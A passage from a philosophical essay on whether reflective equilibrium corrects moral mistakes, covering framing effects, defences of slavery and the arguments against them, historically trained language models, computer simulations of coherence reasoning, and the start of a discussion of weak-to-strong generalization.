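| Philosophers | 79% | 32% |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% |

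Some of this may be reasonable. David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", which makes the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. If it did, the wording should have had the same effect in the second scenario, but answers there moved towards the ones people gave under the opposite wording.

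The order of the trolley cases also mattered. On average, participants rated the badness of using the switch to divert the trolley at 3.2 if they judged it first, and 4.2 if they had just judged the push or the trapdoor. Among those who saw the push, 24 percent rated it and the switch as equally bad when the switch came first, compared with 45 percent when the switch came second. Philosophy professors who specialised in ethics were no less affected by the order. When the switch came first, 26 percent of them gave their two cases the same rating, compared with 56 percent when it came second. The shift among other philosophers was smaller, from 42 to 52 percent, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

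The researchers also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order and framing effects were no smaller. Among the philosophers, 77 percent knew about the trolley problem and 62 percent knew about framing effects, but this familiarity didn't help. Claiming expertise or having had a stable opinion beforehand didn't help either.

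People can use psychological theories to compensate for such biases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, but knowing about a bias evidently doesn't make them do it. The experiment was still a limited test of reflective equilibrium. Median response times ranged from 33 to 98 seconds per case. The two wordings also came with different stories, one about a disease and one about a nuclear accident, so nobody had to face a direct contradiction. Someone who compared both wordings of the same story would probably notice the conflict and have to decide which answer to keep, but the wording they saw first might still influence them.

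Reflection would have more trouble detecting these biases if they also affected people's principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that they did. The doctrine of double effect treats killing as a means as worse than killing as a side effect, and 62 percent of philosophers endorsed it after seeing the cases in one order, compared with 46 percent after the other. The 2015 study did not reproduce this result, as 59 percent endorsed the doctrine after one order and 62 percent after the other. But the study did find that the choice of cases influenced another principle. Of the philosophers who had judged the trapdoor case, 32 percent said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way was morally better than harming them less directly, compared with 22 percent of those who had judged the push. If a case can change both a person's judgment and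 the principle they use to check it, the judgment and principle may agree even when both are wrong.

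## Slavery, its defenders and the record of moral correction

American defenders of slavery had decades before the Civil War to reconcile their judgments and principles, while opponents kept pointing out the conflicts. The defenders' writings are therefore a historical test of how seeking coherence affects a moral mistake that much of a society shares.

### How Fitzhugh made slavery coherent

Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves, declared in 1776 that all men are created equal. Southerners who accepted both slavery and the Declaration of Independence faced a contradiction, and John M. Grammer's encyclopedia article *Sociology for the South* describes how they tried to escape it. Many of Jefferson's contemporaries freed their slaves. Later generations kept theirs and argued that Southern slaves were an exception to the principle of equality. George Fitzhugh, a little-known Virginia lawyer, rejected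 the principle itself.

| Response to the contradiction | What happens to equal rights | What happens to slavery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free the slaves | Kept | Given up |
| Treat Southern slaves as an exception | Narrowed | Kept |
| Fitzhugh's response | Given up | Kept, and extended in principle to some white people |

Jefferson had written that most people were not born with saddles on their backs for a favoured few to ride. Fitzhugh replied in 1854 that some people were, and that "the riding does them good." Three years later, in *Cannibals all! or, Slaves without masters*, he explained that earlier defenders of slavery had been afraid to offend a public attached to its "long-cherished political axioms", which conflicted with their defence. He had attacked those axioms, nobody had complained, and he concluded that they had outlived their day. He was openly revising a principle to protect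 his judgment that slavery was right.

Fitzhugh found a second contradiction in the view that slavery was wrong in general but black slavery was an exception. People who held this view defended the exception by citing the Bible and the practice of most nations in history, but those authorities also approved of slavery among people of the same race. If slavery was wrong in general, the authorities were mistaken and could not support the exception. Fitzhugh therefore defended slavery in the abstract. He thought that almost all black people needed masters, and that white children, women, and the very weak, poor and ignorant needed "some protective and governing relation of this kind." He allowed that liberty would remain a blessing for white Americans while land was plentiful, perhaps for centuries. Consistency still made his view worse, because it extended the view to people whom a less consistent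 defender would have left alone, much as Clara's principle required killings in crowds she had never thought about.

Slavery also seems to conflict with concern for the weak. Fitzhugh answered this with background theories. In economics, he held that labour creates all value and that employers take part of it as profit. He claimed that masters took a smaller share than employers, and that they supported their slaves in infancy, sickness and old age. He also held that people are social by nature, against John Locke's idea that society rests on a contract between free individuals. In *Sociology for the South* (1854), he added the psychological theory that people love those who depend on them, and so masters love their slaves. Anyone who accepted all this and cared about the weak would have a reason to favour slavery.

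Fitzhugh did much of what wide reflective equilibrium requires. He considered a rival theory of society, read abolitionist newspapers, travelled north to meet abolitionists and corresponded with them. He also looked for independent support. After publishing his theory of society, he bought a copy of Aristotle's *Politics* and was surprised to find the same theory there, with the same illustrations. He thought his case was also strengthened by the fact that the Scottish writer Thomas Carlyle had begun attacking free society at about the same time as he had. But as in Lewis's example of the witnesses, agreement is good evidence only if the witnesses are independent and have some access to the truth. Aristotle had influenced European thought about slavery for centuries, so Fitzhugh could have absorbed his ideas without reading him. On whether slaves were happy, Fitzhugh relied on his own observations,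 and reported that he had rarely met a slave who was not devoted to his master.

His system still contained a contradiction. He argued that liberty and equality set people at war with one another, but he also praised the South for coming closer than the North to liberty and equality among white people. A more careful thinker would have noticed this, but could have resolved it without rejecting slavery by saying that a society can sustain equality among its masters only if it has slaves.

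Fitzhugh was an unusual defender of slavery. Grammer notes that the editor of a large proslavery anthology in 1860 left him out because people considered his views needlessly extreme. But Fitzhugh shows that the contradiction could be resolved by giving up either of the conflicting beliefs. He also illustrates an idea that Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, attributes to Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji: a systematically worked-out position is hard to dislodge with considerations its holder accepts. Abolitionists could embarrass most Southerners by citing the Declaration of Independence, but not Fitzhugh, who had already rejected it.

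### Douglass's argument from inconsistency

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in 1838, made the best-known argument of this kind in his 1852 speech *What to the Slave Is the Fourth of July?* He pointed out that Americans called it self-evident that all men were created equal, yet held a seventh of the country's inhabitants in bondage. Their laws assumed that slaves were fully human, even though some Americans doubted it. Virginia punished black people with death for seventy-two crimes, and white people for only two of these. Southern states also made it illegal to teach slaves to read, but no state had such a law for cattle. Finally, Douglass said that every man knew slavery was wrong *for him*.

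The first argument worried slavery's defenders. Albert Taylor Bledsoe's proslavery treatise *Liberty and Slavery* devotes a section to the argument from the Declaration and says that abolitionists regard it as one of their "great strongholds". That argument has no force against Fitzhugh. The second has none either, because he accepted that slaves were human and counted them as members of the master's family.

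The third is harder for him. He could say that slavery is good for weak people and bad for strong ones, but his system would then depend on the factual claim that the people in slavery are better off there. Douglass was evidence against that claim. He had chosen to escape slavery and was now one of the finest speakers in the country. But Douglass did not expect to win by argument, and he told his audience that the times needed "scorching irony, not convincing argument."

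### Anderson on what corrected the mistake

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has defended a similar view in a series of lectures and papers. Her 2015 address *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* examines the arguments that white abolitionists used against slavery. Appeals to the Golden Rule and the equality of all people before God did not settle the dispute, because slavery's defenders accepted both principles but disagreed with abolitionists about how to apply them. Asking the defenders to imagine changing places with a slave failed for much the same reason. Anderson thought reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the abolitionists either, because many of them shared their opponents' beliefs about authority, the Bible and race.

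According to Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Elizabeth Anderson thinks that people with unaccountable power over others bend facts or principles to make their duties less demanding, often without realising it. One of her examples is the French philosopher Condorcet, who opposed slavery. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she points out that he wanted equal rights for women immediately but would have kept most slaves in bondage for decades. Tam reports that he justified the delay by imagining that freed slaves would form mobs and take revenge. He also imagined that their masters, whom he had accused of rape and murder, could teach them to use their freedom responsibly.

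Condorcet's false beliefs about the colonies made the cases of women and slaves look different to him. Without those beliefs, his views on the two would have contradicted each other, and he might have noticed. He could have compared his principles for years without finding the mistake, because it was in those factual beliefs.

Anderson thinks that slaves' resistance corrected mistakes like this. Proslavery writers argued at length that slaves lived better than Northern workers. But slaves kept escaping to the North, and free workers did not go south to become slaves. This is strong evidence against the factual claim that Fitzhugh's argument relied on.

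A determined believer could explain away even this. In 1851, the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright proposed that slaves who ran away suffered from a mental illness, which he called drapetomania. He had little reason to believe in it unless he already thought a healthy slave would want to stay. Daniels's independence constraint rules out this kind of support, but nobody could have forced Cartwright to follow it.

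The escapes also don't show by themselves that slavery was wrong. Fitzhugh compared slaves to children, and children resist what is good for them. Anderson relies on a form of contractualism, the view that right and wrong depend on principles everyone could accept. On this view, mass resistance is direct evidence of injustice. Someone who rejects contractualism can still learn from the escapes that slaves were not content, but needs another moral principle to conclude that they should be free.

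Anderson also credits resistance with making powerful people listen. Tam describes Anderson's account of how slaves in the French Caribbean and the American South ran away, broke tools and fought back until the authorities granted concessions such as free Saturday afternoons and a right to complain of abuse. Some officials may have learned from this how brutal the masters were, while others may only have wanted the unrest to end. Pressure can make people attend to evidence, but it can also make them give in to a group that is wrong, so a concession is weak evidence that anyone's moral beliefs have improved.

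Practical experience could also test moral beliefs. The abstract of Anderson's *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) describes the free labour systems of Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery as "experiments in living", which people can use to test their principles. The results needed interpretation. Tam reports that white observers saw freed people refuse long hours and concluded that they were lazy. Anderson replies that they were growing their own food, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. They were also refusing to work under a boss, which the same observers admired in white people. The disagreement resembles the one between Tobias and his neighbour about the weeping servant. Anderson's remedy is to let everyone affected help design the experiment and interpret its results, which would have let the freed people explain what they were doing.

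In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) wants to show that abolition was progress without assuming that slavery is wrong. She proposes to judge the process that produced a change rather than the change itself. If a process reduces bias, we have reason to trust its result, as we trust a drug trial more when neither doctors nor patients know who received the drug. This approach is sensible, but people also disagree about which influences are biases. Fitzhugh, who defended slavery, was probably right that the employers who profited from free labour were biased too.

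### Whether argument did more than Anderson allows

Some people did change their behaviour when they saw an inconsistency. Examples include the Virginians who freed their slaves and the case of Elizabeth Freeman, a slave in Massachusetts. The state adopted a constitution in 1780 declaring that all men are born free and equal. Freeman found a lawyer, sued her owner and won her freedom in 1781. Two years later, the state's chief justice told a jury that slavery was inconsistent with the constitution. Freeman resisted by making an argument, so argument and resistance are hard to separate here. Her argument succeeded because the court, unlike Fitzhugh, would not give up the principle.

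Elsewhere the same debate polarized people. Ryrie (2015), in *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, describes how some Protestants opposed slavery with growing force while others defended it "ever more idealistically." People who had tolerated slavery as a fact of life had to decide what they thought of it, and some decided that it was good.

Tam argues that Britain doesn't fit Anderson's account at all. Until the 1770s, few Britons opposed the slave trade, but most regarded it as a necessary evil. Its defenders in Parliament avoided questions of justice and talked about commerce. The campaign that began in 1787 and ended the trade in 1807 consisted mainly of white Britons, with a small minority of former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano. Tam concludes that the British public already knew slavery was wrong and went along with it because everyone else did. Campaigners succeeded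 by making the trade a matter of national shame.

Even Anderson's opening example is disputed. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, she begins her lecture on social movements with John Newton, a slave-ship captain who had no scruples about the trade until abolitionists began to challenge it. Tam replies that Newton may have changed his mind earlier but spoken up only once the campaign was under way.

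The historian Christopher Brown also doubts that ignorance was the problem. On the Revolution 250 Podcast, he says that his book centers on the gap between people's moral sentiments and their actions. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he attributes the timing of the British campaign to new political and moral values that emerged from the American Revolution. If Tam and Brown are right, British abolition is weak evidence about whether reflection corrects moral *beliefs*, because the beliefs were already mostly sound. Reflection did badly in the American South, which is a better test.

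According to a summary of Brown's work by 80,000 Hours, people in many civilisations questioned slavery, but no lasting campaign against it existed before the British one. Slaveholding societies had many principles that conflicted with slavery, so if pointing out contradictions were enough, someone should have succeeded sooner. The same evidence suggests that resistance alone is not enough either, since, as Tam notes, slaves have rebelled throughout history.

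Animals are the hardest case for Anderson. They cannot organise or make demands, and neither can infants or future generations, so none of them could benefit if a group's treatment improved only when its members did these things. But Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and many people have stopped eating meat because of arguments such as Peter Singer's. Singer appeals largely to consistency. We don't think a person's suffering matters less because they are less intelligent, so we shouldn't think this about an animal's suffering. He also describes what happens on farms and in laboratories, where the animals' struggles and cries are evidence of what they feel. Argument can therefore partly correct moral views without a movement of the oppressed, at least when people already accept the principle and can learn the facts. The change has been slow, though, and most people who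 hear the argument still eat meat.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a boy in the slaveholding South, helps a slave named Jim escape down the Mississippi on a raft. Huck feels increasingly guilty because he thinks he is helping to steal from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never done him any harm. When Jim says he will get someone to steal his own children if their owner won't sell them, Huck is shocked, because that man has never harmed him either. He paddles off to turn Jim in, but when two men looking for runaway slaves ask whether his companion is white or black, he can't do it. He says Jim is white, and afterwards he despises himself for being weak.

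In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett distinguished Huck's feeling of sympathy for Jim in this episode from a moral judgment that Jim should be free. Huck never makes that judgment. Every reason he can state is a reason to turn Jim in, and only his sympathy counts against doing so. He decides that he is bad at doing right and may as well stop trying, rather than concluding that his principles are wrong.

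Huck's principles and judgments agree, so narrow reflective equilibrium would not change them. Rawls's conditions for considered judgments would make correction harder, because they exclude judgments made when a person is upset or unsure, as Huck is when he lies to the men. Even the looser versions of the method, which let people weigh hesitation and emotion, would work only if Huck treated his feeling as possible evidence about Jim and not just as a weakness. DePaul's radical version comes closest to correcting Huck's view, since it lets experiences change a moral view directly.

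We already know that slavery was wrong, so we can see that Huck's sympathy for Jim was sound. Huck could have had some reason to trust it without knowing this. He learned his principles from people who owned slaves or lived among those who did, while his sympathy came from travelling with Jim and hearing how much he missed his family. Huemer advises giving more weight to judgments that a known bias doesn't predict. This would favour Huck's sympathy, because his upbringing and fear of punishment both pushed him the other way.

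However, friendship is also a bias, and Huck's sympathy is not selective. Earlier in the book he feels sorry for a gang of murderers trapped on a sinking steamboat. Bennett advised people to keep checking their principles against their sympathies, while accepting that a good principle must sometimes override a feeling.

Sympathy can also support a bad theory. Fitzhugh wrote tenderly about robbed birds' nests and bruised lilies, and argued that the same feeling protected slaves, because their weakness won their masters' affection. Huck's sympathy began with what Jim wanted, whereas Fitzhugh assumed from his theory that he already knew what slaves wanted, so he could not learn anything unexpected by sympathizing with them.

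### Language models trained on the past

Nobody can rerun the history of slavery with better reasoners, but researchers have begun training language models on texts from past periods. Such a model could in principle start from a period's moral views and then reflect on them.

In *ProgressGym* (2024), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues studied moral change by training language models on historical texts. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, almost all in English. They trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model separately on each century's texts, from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, which gave them 18 models. They asked each model thousands of questions about its values and reduced the answers to 19 numbers, such as how strongly the answers favour loyalty or oppose causing pain.

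These models stand in for the people of their centuries in three tasks. In the first, an AI system must keep up with human values as they change from century to century. In the second, it must anticipate the values of later centuries. In the third, the AI system and the simulated people influence each other, and the score measures how far the people's values move towards those of later centuries. The researchers compared a method that trains the AI on each century's preferences as they arrive with two that extend past changes into the future. The table shows the better score for each method with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Higher scores are better, but they cannot be compared across tasks.

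| Method | Keeping up | Anticipating | Mutual influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train on current preferences | 7.03 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Extend past changes, simple version | 6.95 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Extend past changes, more complex version | 6.68 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

The differences are mostly small, and Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. Their way of measuring progress matters more for the question about coherence. They deliberately make no assumption about which direction is better, so a model scores well by matching whatever values came later. If slavery had spread in the nineteenth century, a model that predicted this would have scored well. Extending a trend also differs from reasoning about whether a practice is right.

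Another limitation is that Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, and further training on old books may not remove what it learned. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, trained a modern model on a few hundred passages from 1905 to 1914 and asked experts to pick the real period passage out of four. The experts chose the real one 56 percent of the time and the retrained model's version 30 percent. Qiu and colleagues used far more text, but they also report that their models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

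The alternative is to train a model from scratch on old texts only. Underwood and colleagues trained GPT-1914, a small model, on books published between 1880 and 1914. It imitated the period's style much better than a modern model following instructions, but it often wrote incoherently. Talkie-1930, released in April 2026, is much larger and was trained on texts published up to 1930. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), a historian asked 100 copies of Talkie what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. One answer named James Buchanan as president and Abraham Lincoln as his likely successor. Talkie therefore mixes views from more than a century, including those of slavery's defenders and its opponents.

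None of these projects reports testing whether such a model, given time to reason, rejects a moral view that dominates its training texts. A good test would need to separate reasoning from memory, because if Talkie condemned slavery, it might only be repeating Douglass.

The simplest precaution is an early cutoff. English texts from before 1750 contain some opposition to slavery, though little. The Boston judge Samuel Sewall published an attack on it in 1700, and John Saffin answered him point by point the following year. The researchers would have to remove Saffin's defence as well as Sewall's attack, because a model could learn Sewall's objections from Saffin's replies. An early cutoff also leaves much less text. The main collection of early English books in ProgressGym has about 7 billion characters, or perhaps 1.5 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that models process. GPT-1914,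 which was too weak to reason well, learned from 26.5 billion tokens.

Later knowledge can also enter a collection of period texts in other ways. In his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, Owain Evans warns about catalogue information attached to old documents, and modern introductions and footnotes carry the same risk. He also points out that later generations chose which documents to keep, so even a perfectly dated collection reflects their interests. Because period text is scarce, he suggests training a weak model on clean period text and using it to write more. This keeps modern text out but can't add ideas that the period lacked.

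Training a model to reason creates a further risk, because developers usually rely on modern examples and modern judges. Talkie's developers used old etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides to teach it to converse. To teach reasoning, researchers could use mathematics and logic problems, whose answers they can check without moral judgment. They would also have to ask the model about slavery along with many other practices, so that the question did not suggest that something was wrong with slavery.

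The test would need to compare models trained on different texts. Researchers could train one model with all antislavery texts removed, and a second that also read slaves' own accounts of their lives, with any explicit arguments against slavery taken out. If only the second came to reject slavery after reasoning, that would support Anderson's view that reflection needs evidence from the people affected. If the first did too, coherence reasoning would have achieved more than it did for Fitzhugh. A third model, trained on texts that condemn slavery, would show whether long reasoning simply unsettles whatever view a model starts with. The researchers would also have to read the models' reasoning, because a model could resolve the contradiction between slavery and equal rights by giving up equal rights.

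## Computer simulations of reflective equilibrium

Fitzhugh went through the debate over slavery only once, so nobody can check whether one different judgment or a weaker preference for consistency would have led him to a different conclusion. In a computer simulation, researchers can change one thing at a time. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turned the method into rules that a program can follow, and several later studies use its model.

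### The model

A topic in the model is a fixed list of sentences together with their negations. Arguments link the sentences, so accepting some commits a person to others. The simulated person has commitments, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, which is a set of sentences that serve as principles. The commitments may contradict one another indirectly, but the theory must be consistent.

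Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, assess the person's position:

- account = 1 − (d/n)²
- systematicity = 1 − ((p − 1)/q)²
- faithfulness = 1 − (c/n)²

Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments. The topic has n sentences, not counting negations, and d is the total penalty: 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory that the person hasn't accepted. Systematicity is high when a theory has few principles (p) and many consequences (q, which includes the principles themselves). Faithfulness measures how much of the starting point survives, and c is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. New commitments don't reduce faithfulness. Because of the squares, one misfit lowers the score only slightly, and each further misfit lowers it by more.

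A weighted sum combines the three measures. The weights can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1. With the ones that Beisbart and colleagues used in their examples, the formula is

score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

The person begins with some commitments and looks for the theory that gives the highest score. They then hold that theory fixed and choose the commitments that give the highest score, then choose a theory again, and so on until neither step changes anything. They choose at random between equally good options. The process always stops, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many positions. But it can miss the best state, the position with the highest score of all, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. Beisbart and colleagues call a position a full reflective equilibrium if it is a best state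 and its commitments are exactly what its theory implies.

They describe this as a model of narrow reflective equilibrium. It can include background theories as extra links between sentences. But it gives every commitment the same weight, so in its present form it can't represent evidence that a judgment is unreliable. The psychological findings that made Anna doubt her view of the distant child would have no effect unless they contradicted one of her commitments.

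### Five judgments with one, two or three mistakes

Beisbart and colleagues tried out the model on seven sentences that have no content and are linked in a particular pattern. The same pattern fits Anna's question about whom she must help. Two of the seven sentences are then rival principles:

- The small-cost principle: we must help anyone we can save at small cost.
- The nearness principle: we must help in every emergency we come upon, whatever the risk, and we owe nothing to people far away.

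The other five are judgments about cases. Suppose the small-cost principle is true and nobody has a duty to enter the burning house. The last three columns show judgments Anna might start from.

| Case | Small-cost principle | Nearness principle | One mistake | Two mistakes | Three mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy cheap medicine for a neighbour who is slowly dying | Must help | No answer | Must help | Must help | Must help |
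| Make a small donation that would cure a child abroad | Must help | No duty | Must help | Must help | No duty (wrong) |
| Pull a child out of a pond beside her path | Must help | Must help | Must help | Must help | Must help |
| Give a small sum to save someone from a famine abroad | Must help | No duty | Must help | No duty (wrong) | No duty (wrong) |
| Enter a burning house she is passing, at the risk of her life | No answer | Must help | Must help (wrong) | Must help (wrong) | Must help (wrong) |

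All three mistakes could have the same cause. If Anna's sympathy depends on nearness, she will demand too much of herself when the victim is nearby and too little when far away.

Suppose she starts with one mistake. The small-cost principle alone scores 0.982, but it doesn't cover the burning house. Adding the duty to enter the house as a second principle raises the score to 0.986, so she adopts both. She then accepts everything that her theory implies, which brings the score to 0.989. Now that everything else fits, a single misfit lowers the score only slightly, so she can raise it to 0.993 by removing the second principle. Finally, she gives up the judgment about the burning house, which her theory no longer supports, and reaches 0.998. No other position scores higher. She no longer holds her one mistaken judgment, but she has no opinion about the burning house rather than the correct one.

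If Anna starts with three mistakes, every number is the same, including her final score of 0.998. The nearness principle takes the place of the small-cost principle, and the neighbour takes the place of the burning house. Anna adopts the nearness principle, rejects the small-cost principle and gives up the judgment that she must buy the medicine. Of the two correct judgments about cases she started with, she keeps only the one about the pond.

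If she makes two mistakes, the principles fit her judgments equally well, and the model has two best states. Whether she drops both mistakes or gives up two correct judgments is random.

The model doesn't represent which sentences are true. Suppose people really do have a duty to enter the burning house. Then the column with one mistake actually contains none, and the same steps, with the same scores, lead Anna to give up a true judgment. A model without a true answer can measure whether judgments cohere, but not whether they have been corrected. We can call Anna's change of mind a correction only because we decided beforehand which principle was true.

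### What the weights decide

Whether Anna starts with one mistake or three, one of the principles fits four of her five judgments. She can deal with the remaining judgment in three ways, and each lowers the score from 1 by a different weight divided by 49.

| What Anna does with the odd judgment | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| Gives it up | Faithfulness weight ÷ 49 |
| Turns it into a second principle | Systematicity weight ÷ 49 |
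| Keeps it although her theory doesn't imply it | Account weight ÷ 49 |

In the best state, she therefore sacrifices whatever has the smallest weight. In the calculation above that was faithfulness, so she dropped the odd judgment. If systematicity had the smallest weight, she would keep all five judgments, right and wrong. When she starts with three mistakes, no set of positive weights makes the small-cost principle part of the best state, because three of her judgments would then be out of place instead of one.

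The more a reasoner values systematicity, the more willing she is to give up whatever doesn't fit. This removes a mistake when most of Anna's judgments are sound, but when most of them are distorted in the same direction, it removes a sound judgment that a critic could have used to argue her out of the nearness principle. Clara lost her sound judgments about killing in much the same way.

Skill at searching has a similar effect. Suppose the weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Anna now stops early, with two principles and all five of her judgments, at a score of 0.993. The best state still scores 0.998, but she can reach it only by dropping the second principle and the odd judgment together, because dropping either one alone lowers her score. Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, counts about 2.5 million possible positions for these seven sentences.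 A machine that compared them all would find the best state and drop the odd judgment. That would correct an error if Anna had started with one mistake, but it would discard a sound judgment if she had started with three.

Freivogel also points out a flaw in the measure of systematicity. A theory with a single principle gets the maximum score however little it implies, so "Anna must pull the child out of the pond" scores as high as the small-cost principle. If faithfulness has no weight, the best states are all the consistent theories with one principle, each together with its consequences. So the weight on faithfulness protects Anna's mistakes, but it alone connects the best states to her starting judgments.

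### How often people reach a best state

Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random starting points on their seven sentences. In 95 percent of the runs it stopped at a best state, and 75 percent of those were full equilibria. In another 500 runs, with four fixed starting points and randomly varied weights, the figures fell to 88 and 65 percent.

Freivogel repeated both experiments with a new program and got nearly the same results. But with weights of 0.10 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.35 for faithfulness, 98 percent of the runs stopped at a best state and only 5 percent of those were full equilibria. When faithfulness counts for more than account, a best state often contains judgments that the theory contradicts or can't explain. So the runs may reach best states so often only because the weights allow such conflicts to remain.

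The pattern held in a larger experiment with ten random topics and 276 sets of weights. On average, 74 percent of the best states that people reached were full equilibria when account had more weight than faithfulness, and 13 percent when it didn't. In a technical report described on the research project's website, Andreas Freivogel and Sebastian Cacean compared four versions of the model. Some versions fixed the flaw in systematicity, but according to Freivogel the results gave no clear reason to abandon the original.

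Freivogel's poster *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* addresses the garbage-in objection by comparing 11,250 simulated cases with two crude methods of revising one's views. The first finds the smallest set of principles behind the initial commitments and accepts exactly what they imply. The second keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent, and otherwise gives up one of them at random. With one set of weights, the simulated people moved less far from their starting points than the first method would have taken them and removed fewer inconsistencies than the second, but with another set they did better than both. The weights that produced good results generally favoured account and systematicity.

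This is a fair answer to the charge that the method barely changes anyone's views, but a weaker answer to the garbage-in objection, because a person's views can change a lot for the worse. When Anna starts with three mistakes and gives up her judgment about the neighbour, the amount her views have changed counts in the method's favour.

### Whether different starting points converge

If people who start far apart reach the same equilibrium, their starting points matter less. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) generated 13,000 random topics of seven sentences and gave each two random starting points to see how often this happens. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium. In 77 percent of these, only one full equilibrium was possible. In the rest, ties during the process could lead the same person to different equilibria.

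Pairs of starting points did much worse. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (27 percent) the two equilibria were the same. Freivogel calls this respectable for random starting points, but expects convergence to be even rarer among larger groups and on realistic topics, which can easily involve a hundred sentences.

People can also come closer without agreeing on everything. Two positions are compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7 percent before reflection to 31 percent afterwards. However, 17 percent of the initially compatible pairs became incompatible. This happened when only a clumsy theory could cover both people's commitments, so each person chose a neater theory that contradicted the other's. Something similar happens to Anna. Her starting point with one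 mistake and her starting point with three mistakes agree about three cases and disagree about two. After reflection, they agree only about the pond, and they disagree about both principles as well.

In a second experiment, Freivogel took 30 topics and tried all 2,186 possible starting points on each. On a typical topic, about 870 of them led to full equilibria, but there were only 22 different equilibria among them. Critics who say that reflective equilibrium can justify anything are therefore wrong if they mean that there are as many results as starting points. But they are right in the sense that the method alone did not rule out any sentence, since for every sentence in every topic, one full equilibrium included it and another included its negation.

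Freivogel replies that people who discover such differences should question whether they have reached equilibrium, and reflect again. The simulated people couldn't do this, because they never met. The advice would also do little to correct a mistake that almost everyone shares.

A different model, in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023), gives less reason to expect agreement. The model guaranteed that every simulated person would reach an equilibrium and placed many constraints on how they deliberated, but it was still "surprisingly difficult" for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria. Richard Lohse had a more modest goal, according to the project's website, and used the model of Beisbart and colleagues to study when people with very different worldviews could accept the same conception of justice, each for their own moral reasons.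 Rawls called this an overlapping consensus.

Even if the simulated people converged more, this would not show much about whether their views were true. Freivogel thinks they move closer to agreement because few theories are systematic enough to attract them. How systematic a theory is depends on how the sentences are linked, not on which sentences are true.

### Adding probabilities

Commitments in the model of Beisbart and colleagues are all or nothing. Dellsén (2024), in *Probabilifying reflective equilibrium*, starts from degrees of confidence instead. A person looks for the most probable theory among those that are as comprehensive as possible. They are in reflective equilibrium if they accept, or are prepared to accept, exactly what follows from that theory. Since everything they accept follows from one consistent theory, their views can't contradict one another, and they also accept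 whatever their views imply.

Suppose Anna assigns 40 percent probability to a comprehensive theory on which she must help the child abroad, and 30 percent to each of two theories on which she has no such duty. She accepts the most probable theory, and therefore the duty, even though she thinks it 60 percent likely that she has no duty. If she had judged each claim separately, she would have concluded that she has no duty. Dellsén argues that this kind of account explains why philosophers tend to assess moral theories as wholes.

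Probabilities also let the model represent Anna as surer of some judgments than of others, and evidence that her sympathy fades with distance can make a theory less probable without contradicting any of her commitments. The other model leaves out both of these features. But the probabilities are still the person's own, so Tobias could reach reflective equilibrium while keeping his nine gods.

### Simulations with a true answer

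To measure correction, researchers would have to mark one consistent set of answers as true and hide it from the simulated people. They could then give some people scattered mistakes and others mistakes with a common cause, and count how many of their commitments were true before and after reflection. They would also have to vary the number of principles behind the true answers. A method that favours theories with few principles will look good if the truth is simple, but it will remove true judgments if the truth is complicated, as it did when we supposed that Anna really had a duty to enter the burning house.

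The simulations described here measured scores, distance or agreement instead. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) argues that such models use overly simple sets of beliefs, and it develops a theory of coherence for language models in which there are correct answers to find.

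## Language models that correct labels through consistency

Researchers can give a language model questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, and hide the answers from it. They can start the model with faulty answers or none, and count its mistakes before and after it makes its answers more consistent.

### Learning from a weaker model

One way to create a flawed starting point is to train a strong model on a weaker model's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so the weak model stood in for the people. Both models began as pretrained models, which have learned only to predict text and have had no training towards preferred answers. The experiment had four steps:

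1. The researchers split a dataset in half and trained a small model on the correct labels for one half.
2. The small model labelled the other half and made many mistakes.
3. They trained a much larger model, the student, on these faulty labels and tested it on new questions.
4. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling, the best it could do.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the two models the student had recovered:

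gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

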